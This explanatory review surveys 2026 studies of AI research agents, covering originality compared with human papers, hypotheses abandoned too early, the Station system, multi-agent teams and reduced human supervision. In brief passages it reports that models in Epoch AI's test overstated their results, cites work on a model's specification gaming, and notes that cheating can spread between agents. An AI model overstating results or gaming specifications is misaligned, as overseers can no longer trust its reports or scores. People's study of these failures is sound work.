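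Ahmad and colleagues compared the originality of the agents' studies and human work in two ways. In the first, two of Google's Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and a matched set of human preprints from the same months, with the authorship hidden. On a 10-point scale, the agents' studies scored about 2 points higher for experimental rigour and for how well the claims fitted the evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance.

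These results only weakly support either half of the sceptics' view. The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results, and papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The gap in novelty is small, and the judges may not have measured it well, since text-only AI judges elsewhere in the study failed a basic check with scrambled text. Earlier experiments also found that AI judges overrate machine-written ideas. If these judges did too, the real gap is larger.

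The second comparison, in continual learning, shows a much bigger difference. Continual learning means training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones, and it was the agents' largest area of research. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 main studies with 166 papers that leading conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

| Result | Human papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
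| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 76% | 11% |

In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built themselves and did not offer a solution. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) states that agents introduced "far fewer novel concepts", probably on the basis of these findings.

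But the human papers had already passed a selection that favours new methods, while the agents' studies had not. If the conferences accept a quarter of submissions and 90% of accepted papers introduce something new, then at least 22.5% of all submissions do, which is close to the agents' 20%. Many rejected papers surely contain something new too, so selection could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. The agents also had less reason to look for a fix, because their community gave negative results as much credit as positive ones.

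Two other findings are harder to attribute to selection. When agents and people had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use. Chains of citations among the agents' studies were also no longer than chance would produce, which suggests that the agents seldom developed one another's ideas. Sharing scores among the agents did not help, because it made them converge on an early leader.

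### Good hypotheses that agents gave up too soon

Individual projects show where agents lack originality. In what they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is a less reliable test. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a developer can submit many papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

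One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for model usage and separate credits for running experiments, and it could start subagents. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

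The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. This surprised most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, because nine of the eleven had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The group's median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

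Both reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and interesting, and similar to the ones they had started with themselves. Each paper scored at least as high on originality as on any other component, with 3 out of 4 for the personas paper and 2 out of 4 for the tables paper.

The agents then went wrong by testing their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropping them when the results were poor. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the other question, it rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours, then spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". It is the same mistake as the misread null results in the Society study, but here it ended the search for a new method.

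If a small experiment detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that abandons an idea after one failure discards 70% of its correct ideas. The agents usually began with their most ambitious hypothesis, so they discarded their most original ideas first. David Africa, the other reviewer, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

More time would probably not have helped, because both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Over fifteen rounds of revision, a reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without looking for a better approach. Stopping early seems to be common. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which gave agents a set of open scientific problems, had to relaunch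 the agents repeatedly because they often ended a session without a complete answer.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But several of the reviewers' complaints, such as inadequate data and conclusions that did not follow, do not depend on taste. The papers were poor by most standards, but they are better evidence that agents fail to develop original ideas than that agents don't have any.

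### An attempt to invent a training method

The research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which a model had to devise a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models in the main test had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. A program could score the finished methods, but it could not identify which ideas to pursue or determine whether a method was new.

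GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. That figure accounts for its method making training much slower. Without that adjustment, it achieved 35%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also overstated their results.

This standard is demanding because the human technique is a published success, and nobody knows how many researchers would invent something equally good with the same resources. Fable 5's result is especially hard to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research, and they left it out of their own experiments for this reason.

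Epoch AI also tried newer models whose training data probably included the paper. These models didn't have to invent the technique, but they still did not match the original result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the technique from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement it and gave up after several bad experiments. The agents in the shadow evaluations did something similar, but in this case people had already shown that the abandoned idea worked. A system that drops proven ideas after a few failures will also drop many good new ones, so it is hard to tell from its final output how original its ideas were.

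In both of these tests, researchers gave the agents a question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own question and produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers considered the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but not for a main conference, and rated them low for novelty and generality. Such ratings are unreliable, as the novelty experiments showed. It is more telling that the kind of research changed with the one or two sentences that set the area, so even a small amount of human input had a large effect.

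### How much Station rediscovered

If agents fail mainly because they give up too soon, a system that makes them persist should do better. The strongest evidence that such a system can do better comes from Station, a simulated research community. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested Station on three questions from papers that had earned oral presentations at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents received the question and the experimental materials, but not the findings, and had no web access.

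Station runs six agents at a time: three on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. They choose their own directions, run experiments, write to one another and publish papers in an internal archive. Time passes in "ticks", and in each tick every agent receives an update and responds once. For open-ended work, Du and Chung added two mechanisms:

1. A *Supervisor* agent requires each of the others to submit a proposal that explains why a direction is valuable and to commit to it for a fixed number of ticks. It lets them change course early only in exceptional cases, for example if they cannot get an essential piece of software.
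2. In *Meta Reflection*, every agent stops after each 50 ticks to reconsider its work, often from the point of view of a human researcher in the field. GPT-5.5 writes all of these reflections, whichever model the agent normally uses.

After 300 ticks, another agent combines the findings into a report. Du and Chung had divided each original paper into about ten findings before the runs began. They counted a finding as recovered if the report stated something substantially similar and gave evidence for it. GPT-5.5 graded the reports, and a blinded expert's assessments largely agreed with its grades.

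| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a program that learned a puzzle by trial and error make internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent neural networks represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| **Average** | **62.7%** | **15.4%** | **14.4–20.6%** |

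The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 cover versions that ran on each of Station's three models. All the systems had the same total experiment time. The same models recovered several times as much in one environment as in another, so failure on an open-ended task need not reflect a limit of the model.

Du and Chung repeated the puzzle task without the two additions to see what they had contributed. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average project shortened from 67 ticks to 55.5. The biggest loss was in experiments that build on earlier findings. Agents still found signs of planning inside the program, but were less likely to alter those internal representations and check whether the program's plans changed.

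Pausing to reflect can help an agent return to its original question. In one example, an agent had been studying how the program keeps track of walls and corridors, which never move and have little to do with planning. When the agent had to reconsider its direction, it recognised this and applied the same analysis to the boxes that the program pushes around.

However, the additions do not explain most of Station's lead, because even without them it recovered about three times as many findings on this task as the best version of AI Scientist-v2. Du and Chung removed both additions at once, so it is unclear which mattered more.

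There are reasons to be careful with the headline figure. The puzzle paper came out in 2025, before the models Du and Chung used were released, so those models may have learned about it in training. This can't explain much of Station's advantage, since the rival systems used models that could have seen it too. Chung also co-wrote the puzzle paper, and people who know the answer can unintentionally word a question or adjust a system in ways that favour it. The puzzle was also Station's best task and the only one Du and Chung used to test the additions.

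The score also measures only how much of the original paper the agents found, so mistakes and trivial findings in a report do not lower it. As with Co-Scientist's rediscovery, the agents received a question that people already knew was fruitful. They recovered much less on the question about time, which gave them more freedom.

### New findings, and the pull of easier questions

Du and Chung also gave Station two questions that had no published answer to recover. One was about subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait, such as a liking for cats, from training data that seem unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. The agents varied the rank of the student's training update, which limits how complex the change to the student can be, and found that the trait passed on best at intermediate ranks. This is surprising because one might expect a more flexible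 update to pick up more of the teacher's traits. Researchers led by Todd Nief reported the same pattern at about the same time, in a paper that came out after the cutoff of the agents' training data.

At a high rank, the cat preference did not pass to the student, but the agents then restored it by training only the student's early layers. Du and Chung know of no earlier report of this, and confirmed that it works for other traits. They also cite a post in which Lawrence Feng argues that transfer happens at every rank with the right learning rate and enough data, so the effect of rank may depend on how people train the student.

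The second question was how to stop models from misdescribing images. The agents found that halving the output of one component in each of the last two layers, while the model reads its input, raised the number of correct answers on a small test from 28 to 35 out of 40. Here too, people published a closely related method and explanation around the same time.

These results count against the claim that agents originate nothing. The agents had no access to the concurrent papers, and people thought the same findings were worth publishing. But people also reached those findings without agents. The only finding they may have missed is the way to restore the cat preference, which is a modest extension of a result they were already working on.

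Most of Station's other ideas were less promising. One of the puzzle paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5. The author objected mainly that they focused on small details that would reveal little about planning.

Agents also drifted towards easier questions. On the task about time, they were supposed to explain how networks represent and forget information, but they often worked on improving the networks' memory instead. Memory was easier to work on because agents could score it after every experiment, which they couldn't do with an explanation. The Supervisor did little to prevent this, since improving memory is a legitimate research topic and an agent could persist with it for as long as required without answering the original question.

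The author's ratings may themselves be biased against unfamiliar ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports that 6,749 scientists judging AI ideas derived from their own papers favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued the probability of being right over novelty. The proposals from Station were selected because they did not match the puzzle paper's findings, so an expert might have marked some of them down for being unfamiliar. Those proposals would matter most if agents do have ideas people would not.

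But the same survey found limits in the ideas themselves. Models without extended reasoning produced a narrow range of similar ideas. Reasoning models explored more widely, but no model proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction that some effect does not exist, unless asked, while people proposed them more freely. The Society's agents reached many negative results, but mostly by looking for an effect and failing to find it. Proposing from the start that a widely assumed effect is absent is a different skill, and an important one for overturning accepted ideas.

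### Whether these failures belong to outdated models

A common reply to the sceptics is that they are describing models that developers have already replaced. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that evidence of a limitation applies only to the model tested at the time, while evidence of a capability carries over because later models add to it. They point out that scores tend to rise sharply when researchers repeat tests on newer models. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published computational results, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 10% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%.

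This matters for the evidence above because Kirgis and colleagues used the two weaker models on that list. One of their supporting examples is also already out of date. To show that agents adapt poorly, they cited an experiment in which models did not improve at a complex board game even after 30 attempts with a notepad for lessons learned. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially at a board game over just ten playthroughs.

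There are also signs that newer models have more ideas of their own. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compares models on training an image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the settings of an existing solution, such as the length of training, while Fable introduced new techniques.

A better system can overcome a limit even when the model stays the same. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that ScientistTwo uses Claude Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments, like the agents whose papers Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected. Reviewers rated ScientistTwo's papers about equal to the human originals, though Gusev and Bernal Neira admit that the tasks were very different. Station is stronger evidence because Du and Chung gave the systems they compared the same questions and models.

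So it would be a mistake to treat the rejected papers or the 15% as lasting limits. But the argument that the models were outdated has a gap. Nearly all the improvements it relies on come from tests with a definite right answer or an automatic score, and the sceptics already agree that agents are getting better at those. The argument needs open-ended tests that successive models have taken under the same conditions, and few such tests exist. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it found more realistic data than Opus 4.8 had used but still made no novel contribution. Epoch AI's newer models had probably seen the answer, so their higher scores do not show that they had become more inventive.

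The question also remains open for the most recent models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees when given real tasks from Epoch's own work. This tests current models on messy work, though being a good employee is different from having original ideas.

### Whether the gap is widening

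In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan go further and describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. All three also worked on the shadow evaluations. The year's results in mathematics fit this description because a proof assistant could check the most famous of them.

Such a gap could plausibly grow because of how models are trained. On a scored task, developers can reward a model millions of times for raising its score. They have no comparable reward for choosing a good question or recognising that a failed experiment was too small. Improvements in this kind of training would therefore help more with verifiable tasks than with open-ended ones.

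But showing that the gap is widening requires measuring two rates of progress, and researchers have measured only one of them well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Agents may be improving more slowly at open-ended research, or they may be improving at a similar rate but haven't been tested repeatedly enough to show it. Station's results suggest that at least some of the gap comes from how people set agents up. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations on newer models, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article on the same project, treats how quickly agents will overcome their current limits as an open question.

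The gap could also narrow if developers found a way to score judgment. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could serve as a training signal for research. Their own reviewing agents rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so this doesn't show that the agents could recognise a good one. Evans describes a more direct attempt, in which a fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings predicted those ratings up to 27% better than leading models did and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

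That would help agents avoid the trivial questions that Station's expert complained about. But the scientists in the survey preferred ideas like their own, so a model that learns to please them will learn that preference too. Agents trained this way could become much better at producing research that people recognise as good, while becoming less likely to suggest ideas that people would not have thought of themselves.

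## Whether many agents find ideas that one agent would not

A group of agents might cover a wide range of ideas even if each agent's ideas are fairly conventional, provided the agents don't all produce similar ones. According to Gao and colleagues, who built AutoScientists, systems that follow a single line of research have difficulty exploring several directions in parallel and keeping track of which ones have failed.

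A group of agents can outperform one agent for three reasons. It usually does more computation. Its members may start from different places, so they repeat one another less. They may also exchange findings, so that one agent reaches an idea it would have missed without another's work. Only the gain from exchange depends on having a group, because a single agent can work for longer and try different starting points one after another.

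Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a particular idea in a day. If ten agents work separately for a day, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. One agent that makes ten fresh attempts on ten successive days has the same chance. The ten agents finish sooner, which may matter a lot, but they don't find anything that one agent would not find given more time. A fair test therefore gives the single agent the same computing budget as the whole group.

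The best-known swarms used far more tokens than an ordinary session with one agent. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the subagents behind the new bound on zeta zeros wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics, and OpenAI's agents produced about four thousand times as many on the Navier–Stokes problem. Comparing either swarm with an ordinary one-agent session would mostly show the effect of using more tokens rather than more agents.

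### Equal budgets on tasks with known answers

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis, software repair and crafting objects in Minecraft. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total budget of reasoning tokens, so each agent in a team had fewer tokens than an agent working alone.

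| Arrangement | How it works | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Works alone with the whole budget | 46.6% |
| Independent team | Agents work separately, and their answers are joined without any comparison | 37.0% |
| Decentralised team | Agents debate until they agree | 47.7% |
| Centralised team | A coordinator assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% |
| Hybrid team | A coordinator directs agents that can also message one another | 45.2% |

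On average, the teams did no better than a single agent, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a centralised team raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. In Minecraft, an independent team lowered success from 56.8% to 17.0%, and the other teams also did worse than a single agent. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, arranging the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages to each other used up budget they needed for the task.

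The most robust finding was that extra agents tended to lower success on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, teams will be less useful for any given task as models improve, though people will also give the models harder tasks.

The independent teams did almost ten points worse than one agent with the whole budget. Letting the agents communicate recovered that loss but added almost nothing more, so communication seems mainly to have made up for splitting the budget. However, the independent teams had no way to select their best answer. Separate attempts are far more useful where a program can score every attempt, as in much machine-learning research.

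The budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues report that teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as one agent, and one passage describes this as extra tokens. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, which makes their failure to do better overall more significant. A bigger limitation is that none of the tasks required a new idea. The task closest to open exploration was web research, where teams that debated did 9.2% better than one agent.

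### Finishing more of the work

Teams of agents did much better on tasks closer to scientific research, but they had larger budgets. *ST-Bench* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents and multi-agent setups, all running on GPT-5, on 100 data-analysis tasks from published Earth-science papers, such as predicting river flow. Nine of the ten multi-agent setups beat the cheapest single agent, and the best scored nearly three times as high.

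That score multiplies the share of queries on which a system produces usable numbers by the share of targets that those numbers meet. For example, an agent that produces usable numbers on 30% of queries and meets 60% of the targets would score 0.18. A team that meets the same 60% but produces usable numbers on 85% of queries would score 0.51. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern. The teams finished more of the work, but when a single agent finished, its results were about as good. The best team took about four times as long to run as a single agent, while a faster team got most of the benefit in less than twice the single agent's time.

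Coverage probably also explains a result in biology. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, describes a preprint in which thousands of agents each interpreted one part of an atlas that records how brain cells respond when researchers disrupt individual genes. Experts who did not know which system had written each interpretation preferred these to a single agent's. The job splits into thousands of parts, and a single agent would have to divide its attention among them. That is a good reason to use many agents, but giving one agent thousands of turns might work as well.

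### Variety and where it comes from

Extra agents add little if they all try the same thing. To measure how varied a group's ideas are, researchers can sort the ideas into categories and calculate the Shannon entropy, in bits:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working in category *i*. If nine agents work in nine different categories, *H* = log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. If seven work in one category and two in another, *H* is about 0.76 bits. Raising 2 to the power of *H* gives the number of equally popular categories that would produce the same *H*, which is nine in the first example and about 1.7 in the second.

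In the weak-to-strong study, where nine agents outscored two researchers, Wen and colleagues used this measure to compare nine agents that each had a different starting direction with nine that had none. At each step, Claude sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods, including self-training, data filtering and curricula. The agents without directions quickly converged on a few families, such as self-training. They improved more slowly and ended with a lower score.

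Both teams had nine agents, so the number of agents can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that varied starting points help. But there was only one team of each kind, and luck matters in a search where a single good idea can decide the final score. No one tested whether one agent could have worked through the nine directions in the same total hours. The variety also came partly from people, who had proposed the directions.

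Entropy also doesn't measure quality, since nine hopeless directions would score 3.17 bits too. The score also depends on the categories used, so two agents that filter data in completely different ways would count as working on the same thing.

### Teams that discuss their ideas

*Many Heads Are Better Than One* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which teams of agents outscored a single agent at generating research ideas. The agents had the backgrounds of real scientists, with the names removed. A randomly chosen leader recruited a team, which agreed on a topic, proposed ideas, voted for the most novel one and wrote an abstract. The experiment used automatic measures to compare the abstracts with papers that people published later. The teams scored 13.8% higher than a single agent for alignment with those papers and 44.1% higher for potential impact.

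Alignment with later papers is a sensible test of whether an idea is timely, but it rewards agents for proposing what people were about to publish anyway, so it is nearly the opposite of a test for ideas that people would miss. The teams probably also used more computation, because every member contributes text in each round of discussion. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) also reports more varied and novel ideas from a team than from earlier systems, but its system adds a planned search of the literature, which may explain part of the improvement.

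The most detailed evidence on discussion comes from Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, which collected solutions to six everyday problems, such as plastic waste and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Five judges rated 4,541 ideas from teams of agents and 341 from human teams without knowing which kind of team had produced each idea. Creativity was the product of novelty and usefulness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151, almost entirely because the agents' ideas were more novel. The people had at most 12 minutes for each problem and many were students, so their scores are a weak guide to what experts could do.

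Single agents already had most of the agents' lead without teamwork, averaging between 0.253 and 0.306 depending on the model. For each model, the best kind of team scored higher than the single agent, with 0.298 against 0.253 for GPT-4.1 and 0.345 against 0.306 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at its high setting. But Hu and colleagues picked the best kind of team after seeing the results, so the gain is probably smaller than it looks.

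Some of their other comparisons better isolate the effect of agents exchanging ideas. GPT-4.1 teams scored 0.212 for creativity without discussion and 0.308 when agents repeatedly proposed an idea and compared it with existing ones. The amount of text they produced did not explain the difference, so the gain seems to come from discussion and not just from more computation. When agents generated ideas without later discussion, those that could see one another's ideas scored 0.033 higher than those working separately. For o3, discussion raised the score only from 0.322 to 0.343. Hu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model already does something like discussion internally. If they are right, current models may gain even less from it.

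Teams of six GPT-4.1 agents did no better than teams of three. Giving agents different personalities didn't make their ideas more creative either, and made them less novel though more useful. Different starting directions did help in the weak-to-strong study, but they gave each agent something to try rather than just someone to imitate.

### How exchange can narrow the search

Seeing another agent's idea can suggest something new to an agent, but seeing its score mainly shows which idea to copy. Maier reports that in controlled trials, the agents in the Society of 936 converged on an early leader when they could see one another's scores. Suppose one approach quickly reaches a score of 60 and can never do better, while another starts at 40 but would reach 90 after a week of work. Agents that see the scores on the first day have good reason to abandon the better approach.

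The Society's citation chains were no deeper than chance would produce, but this is weaker evidence that the agents made little use of one another's work. The 936 agents produced 936 studies, about one each, so each had few chances to extend earlier work. Citations also do not record any influence that passed through the chat rooms.

A discussion can also dilute the best contribution. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that teams performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their strongest member, even when the agents knew which member was the expert. The agents tended to compromise, especially in larger teams. If an expert correctly estimates a quantity at 100 and four others say 60, the average is 68. Compromise also limits the damage that a malicious member can do. But an original idea usually starts with one agent that disagrees with the rest, so a group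 that compromises by habit is likely to lose it.

### Mixing models from different developers

Agents that run on the same model have much the same knowledge and habits, and Maier notes that many of the Society's agents shared blind spots for this reason. An obvious remedy is to combine models from different developers, as Station does. Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, reports that Station obtained new results on five mathematical problems, including a new way to arrange 604 spheres in eleven dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size. Mixed groups can therefore make discoveries, but these results do not show that combining different models was responsible.

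So far, direct comparisons give little evidence that mixing models helps. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixtures on web research, some of models from one developer and some of models from different developers. With a coordinator, mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated did 2 points better, which they attribute largely to the stronger member. In the creativity experiment, teams that combined o3 with models from Google and DeepSeek scored below teams of o3 alone, though above teams of GPT-4.1. Discussion did not improve the mixed teams' ideas, and unstructured discussion made them slightly worse.

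These experiments do not separate the effect of variety from the effect of strength, because adding a different model often meant adding a weaker one. A better test would combine models that are equally good alone but succeed on different problems. For now, using the strongest available model seems to matter more than mixing models from different developers.

### Whether agents ask a narrower range of questions than people

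People in the same field differ in their training, their equipment and the failures they remember. A thousand agents running the same model start with far less variety, so their research questions would probably cover a narrower range. Evans found some evidence of this in the survey of scientists, where no model proposed a null hypothesis unless asked.

Ideas can each be rated highly and still cover a narrow range. If a hundred agents all propose the same unusual solution, each proposal may look more original than a typical human one, but together they contain only one idea. To compare ranges directly, researchers could give the same broad topic to equal numbers of people and agents, without assigning questions, and calculate the entropy of what each group chose to study. In the Society, people had already chosen the topics, so its studies cannot show whether agents would choose a wider range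 than people.

People's ideas may be becoming less varied too. Evans also analysed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that after ChatGPT's release, the range of ideas narrowed and claims that an effect was absent became much rarer. The timing does not prove that AI was the cause, but if it was, comparing agents with researchers who already use AI would understate how much variety agents' ideas lack.

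### What exchange adds beyond running more agents

In the work on the zeta zeros, some subagents gave suggestions to the two that developed the key ideas. This is probably the best example of exchange between agents contributing to a real discovery. A single agent might have done the same with all 31 million tokens, but it would have had to write notes for itself, because no model can consider that much text at once. A note from an earlier session is similar to a message from another agent.

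A single agent can produce more varied ideas when it has a record of its earlier attempts. The model that Artiles and colleagues tested repeated itself far less when it had access to its own list of ideas. Part of what agents gain from a shared archive may therefore come from having a record of what has already been tried.

A long-running agent may find it harder to look at a problem afresh because its notes steer it towards what it has already done. A new agent with a short brief, like the subagents on the zeta problem, hasn't seen the popular approach or the discouraging results. It seems sensible to keep agents apart while they form their first ideas and let them share findings once they have given each approach a proper trial. Sharing too early encourages agents to crowd into the same approach, and cheating can spread through the same channels.

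Communication between agents seems to help them catch mistakes and avoid repeating work, and it can prompt ideas that isolated agents miss. There is much less evidence that it produces ideas that one agent could not find with an equal budget, a good archive and varied starting points. To find out, researchers would need to give a single agent these resources and a previously open problem that a swarm has solved. They would need to use a model not trained on the solution or given access to it, and repeat the attempt enough times to rule out bad luck.

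## How much people should direct the agents

Varied starting points and a good record of past attempts matter at least as much as the number of agents, and people can help provide both. Many researchers would also have a person supply ideas, check each result before the work continues, and correct mistakes. Others think people should set the scope, provide the resources and then withdraw, because the agents lose more by waiting for advice than they gain from it.

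Waiting for a person to check results can slow agents down a lot. Suppose an agent works for two hours and then needs a 20-minute check before it continues. One person who did nothing else could keep about seven agents busy, and only during working hours. By comparison, Claude used about sixty subagents on the zeta zeros.

### An experiment in withdrawing

Gusev and Bernal Neira, who work on optimisation at Purdue University, began on the side of the tight loop. In early 2026 they expected that people would bring the ideas and judgment for a long time, while AI brought speed and breadth. They built several generations of tools on that assumption, and used them to direct the research, point to papers and check every result before the next step. None of the tools got far enough for anyone to judge what it could do. They decided that their involvement had "mostly made the agents stop and wait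 for us", and replaced the tools with a simple procedure:

1. *Define the problem.* The scope could be one topic, a whole field, or a field together with the interests of a named researcher. The description asked for important and useful results over a large number of them. The agents chose which problems to work on.
2. *Provide resources.* The agents had a computer, the field's software and permission to install more, and they usually built their own collection of papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira advise against selecting papers for them, because a selection reflects a person's guesses about what will matter.
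3. *Ask for progress and do not stop.* The prompt described a publishable result as a milestone and not as a place to stop. It also required a fresh agent, with no memory of the work, to review every result.

Gusev and Bernal Neira supplied no scientific ideas and corrected no science, but they decided how many agents could run at once, when to ask for papers or formal proofs, and which of the agents' proposed topics to write up. Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol. All of them ran on one machine through the model developers' ordinary coding programs. Four subscriptions cost $800 a month in total. At the developers' metered prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

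By 25 September 2026 the agents had produced material for 45 papers, 22 of them in complete drafts.

| Area | Potential papers | Complete drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming (optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers) | 22 | 14 |
| Quantum interior-point methods (optimisation on quantum computers) | 15 | 5 |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 | 1 |
| Transport theory | 2 | 1 |
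| Aggregation kinetics (how particles clump together and break apart) | 2 | 1 |

One long document covers nine more of the quantum papers, and the other 14 exist only as notes. In a sixth area, catalysis, the agents proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments, which nobody has run.

Most of the claimed advances are modest. One draft is about how large a heat reservoir must be for a system of size *N* to follow the standard formulas while two phases coexist. Earlier work had shown that a reservoir of order *N*² is enough. The agents claim that the true scale is *N*^(3/2) for the systems they studied. For *N* = 10,000, this is about a million instead of a hundred million. A few drafts are more ambitious. In one, the agents claim to disprove a published conjecture in optimisation, and the draft has a Lean proof of its main result.

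Gusev and Bernal Neira have checked only part of this output and found no major scientific error in that part, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show how much of the rest is sound. They had not yet compared the Lean statements with the claims in the drafts, so a valid proof could prove something other than what the draft claims. They also had not settled how many of the results are new or useful. They expect the drafts to do about as well as a batch of human submissions, but they don't present this as a finding.

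Agents found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of, including some major ones, before any person had looked at the work. In one project, agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Agents later audited the work and found that their checking program had accepted invalid steps. They repaired the program and withdrew the claim, and the final draft reports bounds for 203 problems. The correction is encouraging, but the prompt had required a review of every result from the start, so an earlier review had presumably missed the fault. No person independently reviewed the same material, and such a review might have found other errors.

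The experiment is good evidence that agents can produce plausible theoretical research without ideas or corrections from people, but much weaker evidence that supervision had been holding the agents back. Gusev and Bernal Neira did not run a supervised group with the same models and scope, and models improved during the months they spent building tools. They point out that some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol and not from the newest models, but Sol only became available in July. The amount of output clearly increased when they stopped directing the agents, but it is unknown whether a supervised run would have produced fewer, better papers. That may stay unknown for some time, because more than seven months of checking remain.

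### Fixed workflows and ideas chosen too early

While developing Anthropic's agents that outscored two researchers at weak-to-strong training, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which each agent proposed ideas, made a plan, wrote code, ran a brief test, ran the full training, analysed the results and began again. The agents did worse with this workflow than without it. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents following the workflow rushed into a full experiment anyway. Agents without it first tested the assumption in a small experiment and went on only if it held.

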